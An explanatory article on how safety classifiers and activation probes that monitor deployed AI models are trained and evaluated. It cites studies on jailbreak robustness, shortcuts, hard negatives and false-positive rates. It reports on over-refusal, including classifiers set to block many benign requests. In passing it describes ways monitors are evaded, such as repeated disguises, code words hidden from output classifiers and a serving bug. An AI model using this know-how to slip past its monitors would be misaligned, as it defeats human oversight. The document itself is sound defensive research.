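# Training robust safety classifiers for deployed AI models, and how much training matters compared with architecture

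## What a production safety classifier does and what robustness means

A safety classifier is a model that scores the harmfulness of a request to an AI system, the system's answer, or a whole conversation, so that the system can block it or escalate it to a closer check. AI companies run classifiers beside their deployed language models, mainly to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The companies also train the models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give an answer it should withhold, so the classifier acts as a further barrier. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models.

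A classifier's architecture includes its type and size, what it reads, how it combines the scores of individual words into one verdict, and how it works with other classifiers. Training choices cover the examples, their labels, which errors to penalise, which finished version to use, and retraining. A new system often changes both architecture and training, so it can be hard to tell which caused an improvement. The choice of which errors to count also matters, because a change that improves one measure can have no effect on another.

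### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers, while an output classifier reads only the answer. An input classifier can miss a harmful request that is split into innocent-looking parts. An output classifier can miss a harmful answer written in code words defined in the request, because it doesn't read the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, uses the term "exchange classifier" for a detector that reads the request and the answer together while the model is still writing.

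Most chat products show an answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The classifier therefore has to score the unfinished text repeatedly, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds a threshold. The system cannot take back what the user has already read, and each new score is another chance for a false alarm. If errors at different tokens were independent, keeping the chance of wrongly stopping a 1,000-token answer to 0.1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one per million tokens. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the real requirement is looser, but a long answer is still more likely to be wrongly stopped than a short one.

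The surrounding software matters too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's system, describes one report of an attack that seemed to defeat the system completely. The cause was a fault in the serving code, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Deployed systems respond to a flag in different ways. On the Fable models, Anthropic passes many flagged requests to a less capable model and blocks others outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, one detector pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. This resembles a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and sends only suspicious items to one that needs more. A false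 alarm at the first stage of a cascade uses some extra computing time, but the user loses an answer if the last stage makes the same mistake.

### Probes, external classifiers and prompted classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors. These activations are lists of numbers the model computes at each token to predict the next one. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe needs little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

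An external classifier is a separate language model fine-tuned to assess the text of a conversation. Engineers can train it to produce its verdict as the next word or replace its final layer with one that outputs a score. It uses its own language ability to process the text and does not depend on the monitored model's internal workings, but it requires running a second model on the same traffic.

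A prompted classifier is a general language model that is instructed to judge a conversation but has not been trained for the task. Its developer can reword the instruction or switch to a better model, but has no examples, labels or loss function to adjust. This makes it a useful baseline for measuring what training adds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusual version in which Claude assesses its own conversation after each response. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that the stronger classifier missed.

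McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared all three kinds on the task of recognising conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as those involving medical decisions. Their probes did about as well overall as medium-sized language models, fine-tuned or prompted, with roughly a millionth of the compute. Large prompted models did best. When the researchers allowed only 1% false positives, some models that the probes had matched or beaten overall did better than the probes.

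### From labelled examples to a decision

Training a probe or an external classifier starts with examples that carry a label *y*, equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For each example the classifier computes a number *z*, which can take any value, and converts it into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A loss function then measures how wrong the score is. The standard one is binary cross-entropy:

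L = −[ y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Only one of the two terms counts for any given example. A harmful example with score p adds −log(p) to the loss, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 4.6 for a score of 0.01. A harmless example adds −log(1 − p). Confident mistakes therefore add far more to the loss than hesitant ones. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss over all examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss for Google DeepMind's probes, and Sharma and colleagues apply it at every token of an answer.

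To turn scores into decisions, developers set a threshold above which the classifier flags an item, and 0.5 is seldom the right one. Suppose half of the training examples are harmful, but only one request in 100,000 is harmful in real traffic. A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 in the training mixture. Adjusted for the rarity of harm in real traffic, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 1,000. The scores are accurate for the training mixture but overstate the probability of harm in real traffic. Developers therefore usually set the threshold after training, using data that resembles the traffic they expect.

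### Counting errors

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, so either rate means little without the other.

Researchers often compare classifiers without fixing a threshold by using AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports 1 − AUROC instead, because improvements near 1 are easier to see as a shrinking error.

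AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, but a production system uses a single strict one. If the scores for harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of the same width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of harmful items at a 1% false-positive rate and only 22% at 0.1%. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar gap in practice. Their preferred probe averaged more than 0.95 AUROC on development data, but on the test sets their best probe caught just 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

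The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless examples are tested. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), four probes at their default threshold flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, like these prompts, are called hard negatives. The best probes in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of a pool of benign answers. These numbers shouldn't be used to rank the two sets of probes, because they come from such different material.

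### Why rare harm demands very few false alarms

If a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones correctly flags 90. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Even with this low false-positive rate, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

| False-positive rate | False flags per day | Correct flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
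|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

The table makes the strict settings look better than they are, because a real classifier would catch fewer than 90 harmful requests as its threshold rose. The arithmetic still explains why developers require false-positive rates in production that would seem needlessly low elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their experimental classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. When harm is this rare, the overall flag rate nearly equals the false-positive rate, so developers can estimate the false-positive rate without labeling millions of conversations. Kramár and colleagues likewise use an error measure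 that gives the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks.

Developers can choose a classifier's false-positive rate, though, and they sometimes accept a higher one. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were likely benign, with a wider "safety margin" than at any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. In June 2026 a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers against new threats. Anthropic later moved the boundary of its biology classifier and says it now triggers on many fewer benign requests than at launch. Because developers can choose the false-positive rate, a low rate on its own is weak evidence of a good classifier. A fair comparison holds that rate fixed and measures how much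 harm each classifier misses.

### Distribution shift and adaptive attack

A classifier can do well on examples like those it learned from and fail on others. One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use. It can happen without anyone intending it, as when users write in other languages, paste in whole code repositories, or hold conversations far longer than any training example. McKenzie and colleagues trained detectors called probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested them mostly on text from real people, including medical notes and mental-health discussions. Adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting improved the probes noticeably. Unintended shift is not a response to the classifier, so an error rate measured on a fair sample of the new traffic will hold until the traffic changes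 again.

An attacker can disguise a request, see whether it gets past the classifier, and try another disguise if it doesn't. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of passing, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. Once a disguise works, he can use it again. A 1% false-negative rate that is very good against careless users may therefore be poor against a patient attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, describes sophisticated actors who continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around them.

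The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get past the classifier. Studies define success differently. Some tests count an attack as successful if the classifier misses a disguised request. Cunningham and colleagues also check what the attacker gained. A grader compares the answer with a list of expected details, and the answer counts as harmful if it scores at least half as well as one from an unguarded model. They use this stricter definition because disguises that fool a classifier can also confuse the model. Two disguises of a kind that had beaten Anthropic's earlier system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

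Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to carry out a dangerous project, so a jailbreak that works only once would help them little. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue the search during deployment.

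Many published tests fall between shift and adaptive attack. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes trained only on plainly worded prompts detected about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests. Wrapping the same requests in existing jailbreak templates reduced detection to 87% for the probe on Mistral-7B, 72% on Llama-3.1-8B and 64% on OLMo3-7B. A test on undisguised requests alone would have made the three probes look equally good. But nobody revised the templates after seeing what the probes caught. An attacker free to pick the best template for each probe would do at least this well, and probably better.

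### Drawing the line between architecture and training choice

As a workable rule, two deployed classifiers differ in training if they perform the same computation on each conversation and only their learned weights or threshold differ, and in architecture if the computation itself differs. New examples, corrected labels and a different loss function don't change the compute needed per request, but a larger detector or a second stage usually does.

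The rule is awkward to apply in some cases, such as how a classifier combines its token scores. McKenzie and colleagues count the choice between a mean, a maximum and a weighted average as architecture, but a probe can use one method in training and another in deployment. The probes of Cunningham and colleagues average scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, then switch to a running average in deployment because it needs less memory. Kramár and colleagues train some probes with one method and switch to another afterwards without changing the weights. Under the rule, the method used in deployment is part of the architecture, and a method used only to compute the loss is a training choice.

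The size of the base model is harder to classify as architecture or training. For an external classifier, a larger base model means a larger detector, which is architecture. A probe reads a model that the company built for other purposes, and the probe's designer may not get to choose that model. Its size still has a large effect. Wu and Wei trained one probe design on a million labelled examples to tell true statements from false ones, and its error fell from 0.18 on a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion from the same family. This counts as an architectural difference because architecture includes what a detector reads, although the larger model's better activations are themselves a product of training.

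The random seed sets a classifier's starting weights, so two otherwise identical training runs with different seeds produce different classifiers. The effect of any one seed is luck, but picking the best of several is a training choice. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. The variation between seeds also helps in judging every other comparison, because an advantage of one design over another means little if two runs of the same design differ by as much.

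## Building the training set: written rules, augmentation and harmless look-alikes

Choosing the examples a classifier learns from is the clearest case of a training choice, but real harmful examples are scarce. Few people ask a chatbot for help with chemical weapons, and a company that waited to collect enough of these requests would build its classifier too late. Developers therefore use language models to write many of the examples. These invented requests may not resemble what attackers send. They may also differ from the harmless examples in ways unrelated to harm, and the classifier may learn those differences instead of what makes a request harmful.

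### From written rules to labelled examples

Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and restricted content. For a chemical weapons classifier, the rules on restricted content cover acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading controls on their sale. The much longer list of permitted topics includes harmless chemistry, such as how batteries work, and harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as writing a film review. It also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. Without these examples, the classifier could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal, when it should flag only chemical weapons content.

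Next, a language model writes requests for each rule, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary model would refuse to write the harmful examples, so the researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse. Each example gets its label from the rule it was written for, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

Even this model sometimes refuses. A refusal written in place of a harmful answer would be labelled "harmful" in the training set despite containing nothing harmful, so a separate prompted model filters refusals out of the generated requests and answers. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering and the removal of off-topic answers crucial, but say they did not test all of their practical advice in controlled experiments.

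The pipeline then makes altered copies of the examples, which is called augmentation. It translates them into other languages, paraphrases them, varies the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and applies known jailbreak techniques. Each alteration should preserve the meaning and therefore the label. The pipeline also combines alterations. With 20 alterations, a request has 20 singly altered versions and 380 versions made by applying two different alterations in sequence, such as a paraphrase followed by a translation. Attackers also combine disguises, and a classifier trained only on single alterations may miss the combinations.

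Augmentation can make labels wrong if a paraphrase turns a harmful request into a harmless one. For the attacks in their tests, the researchers gave both the original and the altered request to a helpful-only model, and dropped the altered one if the two answers had too little in common. It also helps to alter the harmless examples, as the researchers did for their prototype. If only the harmful requests were translated, the classifier would learn to treat any foreign language as a sign of harm.

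The last part of the training set is a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, which Anthropic collected from outside contractors rather than from its users' conversations. It helps reduce false alarms because it includes everyday questions that nobody writing rules would think to list. The input classifier's training set also includes requests that set up a code between the user and the model. The classifier learns to flag these whatever the code conceals, to compensate for the output classifier's blind spot.

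Because the rules are plain text, the researchers can respond to a new weakness by editing a rule and generating new examples. In preliminary experiments, they used the same approach to reduce false alarms. They found harmless topics that an earlier version refused too often, added them to the permitted rules and retrained.

### Results of the two versions

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited 405 people to a bug-bounty programme, described the system to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people took an active part, and the researchers received 113 reports. No report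 contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine contained answers that detailed to more than six questions.

The researchers estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They used lower figures in the title ("thousands of hours") and the abstract ("over 3,000", just below the interval). They warn that the estimate may still be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours.

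The prototype was too strict for real use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the researchers had put robustness ahead of everything else. The test was also flawed, because the best attacks mostly exploited its grading. Participants rephrased questions until they seemed innocent, or drew out very long answers that scored points for their length.

To show that the method could work in practice, the researchers built a second version for chemical weapons alone. They tested it on automated jailbreak attempts that included disguises absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86%, when Claude had only its own refusal training, to under 5%. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run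 the model by 23.7%.

These results are not a before-and-after comparison, because almost everything changed between the two versions.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Rules for permitted content | Few, if any | Explicit and extensive |
| Amount of data and augmentation | Smaller | Larger |
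| Attacks from automated red teaming | Included | Left out |
| Base model of the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, before safety training |
| Thresholds | Set for robustness | Reset to limit false alarms |
| Test | People who adapted their attacks | Attacks prepared in advance |
| Effect on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 points more refusals |

These results don't show that the data alone caused the improvement. The new thresholds could account for much of the fall in refusals, and prepared attacks are easier to stop than people who learn from each failure. The researchers also applied their improved methods to the prototype's wider range of weapons, which gives a somewhat closer comparison. The resulting system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic and stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the bug-bounty programme. But its base model, rules and thresholds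 were also new, and the participants had designed their attacks against the older classifiers.

### What the rules for harmless content add

Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence. In one, the researchers removed the examples generated from the permitted rules but kept the contractors' pool of harmless data. Including those examples improved robustness by over 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful ones because the researchers hold the false-positive rate fixed. If a classifier gives high scores to chemistry homework, its threshold has to be high to keep false alarms within the limit, and some harmful requests then score too low to trigger it. Once the classifier learns to give homework low scores, the threshold can come down. Removing any one of the three groups of permitted topics also hurt performance, especially for the output classifier, and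 no single group accounted for most of the benefit.

Classifiers also did better when they started from the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku before its safety training than when they started from the finished model, with the same size, design and training data. The researchers suspect that the finished model had already learned a broader definition of harm, perhaps treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, which made their narrower rules harder to learn.

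Training also made up for a difference in size. The trained Haiku classifiers were more robust than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet was only prompted to do the same job, even with 32 worked examples in the prompt.

The classifiers still struggled with harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. They blocked an extra 3.4% of requests in chats about chemistry, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Architecture helped here, as larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to the limited scientific ability of a small model.

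### How a classifier learns the wrong cue

During training, the loss falls whenever a classifier uses a cue that separates the two labels, even if the cue is unrelated to harm. Suppose the word "explosive" occurs in 60% of the harmful training examples and 1% of the harmless ones. Seeing the word multiplies the odds of harm by 60, so if the two kinds of example are equally common, a classifier that relies on this word alone should give text containing it a score of 0.98. That score is right for the training set but much too high for real traffic, where mining engineers, students and film critics use the word far more often than attackers do. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut.

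Words typical of attacks can make trained classifiers flag harmless prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several classifiers on harmless prompts that contain such words. Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Each sample had only about 113 prompts, so these rates amount to two and twelve false alarms. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. The classifiers differ in both architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

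A shortcut can also make harmful text look safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines WildGuardMix, a public training set for classifiers that judge answers. Its answers to harmful requests include 10,651 refusals, all labelled "harmless". Each label may be correct, but a classifier can learn from this pattern to treat refusal wording as proof of safety. It might then pass a harmful answer that contains a few words of refusal. A second dataset had nearly the same pattern, with only 0.58% of its refusals labelled "harmful".

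The study then measured how strongly refusal phrases and control phrases swayed finished classifiers. For every classifier trained on either dataset, the measure was at least 10.29% higher for refusal phrases. For classifiers trained on a third dataset, Aegis2, the largest difference was 1.38%. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe answers that do more than refuse, for instance by explaining the danger or offering other help. The smaller difference fits the idea that varied safe answers weaken the shortcut, but does not prove it, because the classifiers also differed in other ways.

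A classifier can even learn where an example came from. Developers often assemble training data from public collections, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text, about 105,000 prompts in all. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on new examples from the same collections. Fomin then left out one collection at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the chance that a harmless prompt would outscore a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

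The drop appeared on all four language models in the main tests and ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Another classifier, given the activations that the Llama probe used, correctly identified which collection a prompt came from 89% of the time. Fomin is cautious about the cause, because deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the result, as other features carried the same information. Whatever the cause, testing a classifier on the collections it was trained on makes it look much better than it will be on unfamiliar data.

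### Harmless look-alikes and minimal pairs

One way to keep a classifier from treating alarming words as signs of harm is to include those words in harmless examples too. These examples are called hard negatives, such as a question about why a historical explosion happened. A minimal pair consists of a harmful and a harmless example that differ only in what decides the label. Ordinary augmentation, by contrast, rewords an example and keeps its label. If "explosive" appears equally often in harmful and harmless examples, the word alone doesn't help predict the label, so the classifier has to use other features to lower its loss.

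*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open safety classifier whose training set includes, for every harmful subcategory, an equal number of harmless examples on the same topic, with the same sensitive vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. The paper argues that earlier open classifiers had only a small, improvised set of such examples, so on most topics they could still learn to flag the topic or vocabulary instead of the harmful purpose.

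Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, measured the effect of matching while keeping the classifier the same. The task was to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. The classifier was very simple. It added up a weight for each short sequence of characters it found. Corll sorted the attacks into groups and matched them with harmless examples of similar topic, format and length.

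Training on matched data alone gave an F1 score of 0.837, compared with 0.788 for unmatched data alone. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Mixtures of the two scored in between. Scores varied by less than 0.01 between random seeds, so the difference is probably not due to chance. A later version scored 0.918, but Corll had changed the test set as well as the training data, so the larger gain is weaker evidence of the training data's effect.

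Corll also found that classifiers trained on poorly matched data relied on fragments of words such as "secret" and "password", which indicate a sensitive topic but not necessarily an attack. Classifiers trained on matched data gave more weight to phrases meant to override instructions.

Matching did not teach this classifier to distinguish an attack from a discussion of one. The final version wrongly flagged 51.9% of harmless security documents that quote or describe attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a small language model Meta built for the same task, wrongly flagged 21.3%. A detector that processes words in context did better here, although both rates are far too high for use.

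The order reversed on Corll's main test, where the simple classifier caught 96% of attacks and Prompt Guard 2 caught 44%. That test favoured the simple classifier, which had trained on the same kind of data, while Corll used Prompt Guard 2 as Meta released it. Size alone did not help, since a version of Prompt Guard 2 with four times as many parameters caught almost the same share of attacks.

Hard negatives can also backfire. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the external classifier Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests, each written at several levels of explicitness, to stop it from relying on blunt wording. Afterwards it flagged 9% of harmless requests that contain a violent word, such as a programmer's question about killing a process, up from 0.4% before.

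The researchers then added 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, which increased false alarms instead of reducing them. In one set-up, the classifier caught just 4% of one group of harmful requests. It had learned to dismiss requests written in the style that the safe prompts shared, even when the requests were harmful. The researchers saw the same results with another classifier, Llama Guard 3. Look-alikes that share a recognisable style can therefore replace one shortcut with another, which is a good reason to match each harmless example to a harmful one.

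A model can learn a shortcut even from a matched pair. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example, for training a model to judge answers, in which one answer supplies the illegal instructions requested and the other refuses the same request. The model can't predict the label from the request, which is identical in both cases, but it can from the language of refusal. Pairs made only in this way could strengthen the shortcut in WildGuardMix. A better partner for the harmful answer might be a safe one that discusses the subject at the same length and in the same technical style.

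Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) build minimal pairs of images in *SafetyPairs*. They start with a picture that breaks a written safety policy and change only the part that breaks it. They edit from unsafe to safe because an unsafe picture usually has one offending feature, such as a weapon, while a safe picture could become unsafe in many ways. A language model writes a short editing instruction, and an image model carries it out. Another model then checks the edit by answering yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same.

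The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest. About one edit in five survived, leaving 1,510 pairs. All eight general models in the comparison were 0.2 to 5 percentage points less accurate on these pairs than on an ordinary image-safety dataset. The most common mistake was to call both pictures safe.

Helbling and colleagues also used the edited pictures to train simple probes on image models. They gave the probes 2 to 32 examples per class, with or without the edited, safe versions of the unsafe pictures. Adding the safe versions improved both F1 and AUROC on pictures from the ordinary dataset. They show the gain as curves and give no overall figure. Some of it may come from having more pictures, since they added the edited ones to the existing training set.

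### Filtering easy examples and balancing sources

Developers can also remove the examples that make a shortcut possible. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write conversations with high or low stakes, the first results relied too heavily on telltale words. The researchers then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write requests for each one in different tones, languages and styles. They also trained a word-count model, which uses only how often each word occurs, not word order or meaning. They dropped any example that this model could label with great confidence, because the words alone gave the answer away.

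The filter did not remove the problem completely. In an online summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues describe a false alarm about someone who collected a food delivery through an emergency exit. Jokes about serious subjects, by contrast, lowered the probe's score. The researchers did not publish a comparison with an unfiltered training set, so it is unknown how much the filter helped. A filter like this also has a drawback, because some harmful requests are obvious from their words and a classifier still needs to catch them.

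If one source supplies most of the attacks, a classifier can learn to detect that source's formatting and common phrases instead of harm. Balancing the sources counters this shortcut. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho et al., 2026) limited each source to 8,000 examples and weighted each example by 1/√n, where n is the number of examples from its source. A source 100 times larger than another then appears only 10 times as often in training.

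Their tests do not isolate the effect of this limit, because other parts of the data changed too, but they offer some evidence about the effect of varied sources. When Neves and colleagues had to drop several datasets after a licence check, F1 fell by about 0.16, and training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. Architecture also mattered. On a test with only 50 items, one version of the system had an AUROC of 0.932 with a network that processes text in sequence and 0.847 with one that detects local patterns. On a separate test of 200 prompts, the final system had an AUROC of 0.747, while Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with about 170 times as many parameters, had 0.864.

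Fomin tested balancing more directly, with less encouraging results. Seven standard remedies, including class balancing and several ways of reweighting examples, changed performance on unseen collections by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. One remedy removed the directions in the activations that best identified an example's source. Fomin found that this made the classifier worse because those directions overlapped with the ones that signal an attack.

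In the same study, the choice of which language model the probe read made a larger difference than any attempt to rebalance the data. On unseen collections, the probe's AUROC was 0.829 with Qwen-3.5-2B and 0.920 with Gemma-3-27B. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

An unequal mix of harmful and harmless examples can also work better than an equal one. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using only 1 to 10 real positive examples. Adding many negative examples worked better on average than keeping the two classes equal. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. Synthetic examples can therefore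 supplement a small dataset, but the real examples still need to be varied.

### Who assigns the labels

Developers of moderation systems were concerned with data quality before these pipelines existed. Sharma and colleagues credit *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a 2022 paper by Markov and colleagues at OpenAI, with identifying the importance of data quality and active learning, in which developers choose which examples to label next instead of picking them at random. The OpenAI team also used synthetic data.

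Today a language model often assigns the labels. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. They removed conversations rated 4 to 7 and any with confidence below 8. When people labelled some of the conversations by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time, so the model seems at least as consistent as a human labeller. But the researchers had already removed ambiguous conversations from their test sets in the same way, so the tests leave out the cases on which a classifier is most likely to fail.

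The effect of wrong labels depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose a share ε of the labels, chosen at random, is wrong. For an item whose true probability of harm is p, the ideal score becomes:

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the classifier learns to score a certainly harmful item 0.95 instead of 1, and a certainly harmless one 0.05 instead of 0. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order, so a suitable threshold can still separate them, given enough data. Systematic errors are worse. If labellers always mark one kind of harmless question as harmful, the classifier learns their mistake as a rule, and more data with the same error makes it more confident in that rule.

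Public datasets contain errors of this sort. Corll reviewed 167 examples removed from a collection of prompt injections and found that 34.1% were harmful requests with no attempt to override any instructions. *Shieldstral* (2026) compared each public label with an open language model's verdict and dropped the examples where the two disagreed. This is an easy way to find mistakes, but it also discards correctly labelled examples that were too hard for the language model, which may be the ones the classifier most needs.

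The same tension affects hard negatives. Examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless help a classifier a great deal if they are labeled correctly, but harm it the most if they are mislabeled. Sharma and colleagues left automated red teaming out of the training data for their chemical-weapons classifiers because many of its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the restricted categories that they made the labels less reliable.

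Label errors in the test set also distort the measured false-positive rate. If 1% of the items labeled "harmless" are really harmful, a perfect classifier will flag them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. Such a test cannot show whether a classifier meets a limit of 0.1%. At the strict settings production systems need, developers have to check the labels of flagged items before trusting the measured rate.

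A small classifier can be trained on soft labels, which are probabilities such as 0.8 supplied by a larger classifier, instead of hard labels of 0 or 1. The soft label replaces the hard one in the usual loss function, so the loss is lowest when the smaller classifier gives the same probability. In principle, soft labels carry more information, because they show which examples the larger classifier was uncertain about. Cunningham and colleagues tried them for the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system, using a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 to supply them. Performance was similar to that with hard labels from the synthetic-data pipeline. The larger classifier was also a product of the constitutional method, so its soft labels may have added little new information. The result suggests that hard labels can be good enough for a developer with a pipeline like Anthropic's, and they save the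 work of training and running a second model.

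## Long inputs and multi-turn conversations: changing the data or changing the detector

Developers train most safety classifiers on short examples, usually a single request or answer, but many real inputs are far longer or span dozens of messages. A developer can prepare a classifier for these inputs by adding similar ones to the training set, or by changing how the classifier combines information from across the input. Kramár and colleagues did both with probes for Gemini, Google's family of language models, so their study allows a fairly direct comparison of the two.

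### The Gemini study

The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and both kinds of question resemble everyday programming. Each probe uses the activations from one layer in the middle of the model and does not use the model's answer.

The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless requests and 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers also list harmless look-alikes among the training conditions, but don't count them separately. The test covered nine conditions, four of which were missing from the standard training set.

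| Test condition | Content | In the standard training set? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Coding requests from real users | Yes, but from a different Google service |
| Short look-alikes | Harmless security questions, for example about past incidents | Yes |
| Short attacks | Harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens | Yes |
| Multi-turn look-alikes | Security conversations that stay harmless | Yes |
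| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that start harmlessly and escalate | Yes, 41 examples |
| Long harmless inputs | Coding requests with whole code repositories attached, over 900,000 tokens on average | No |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed before, after or between repositories | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by published methods | No |
| Automated red teaming | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | No |

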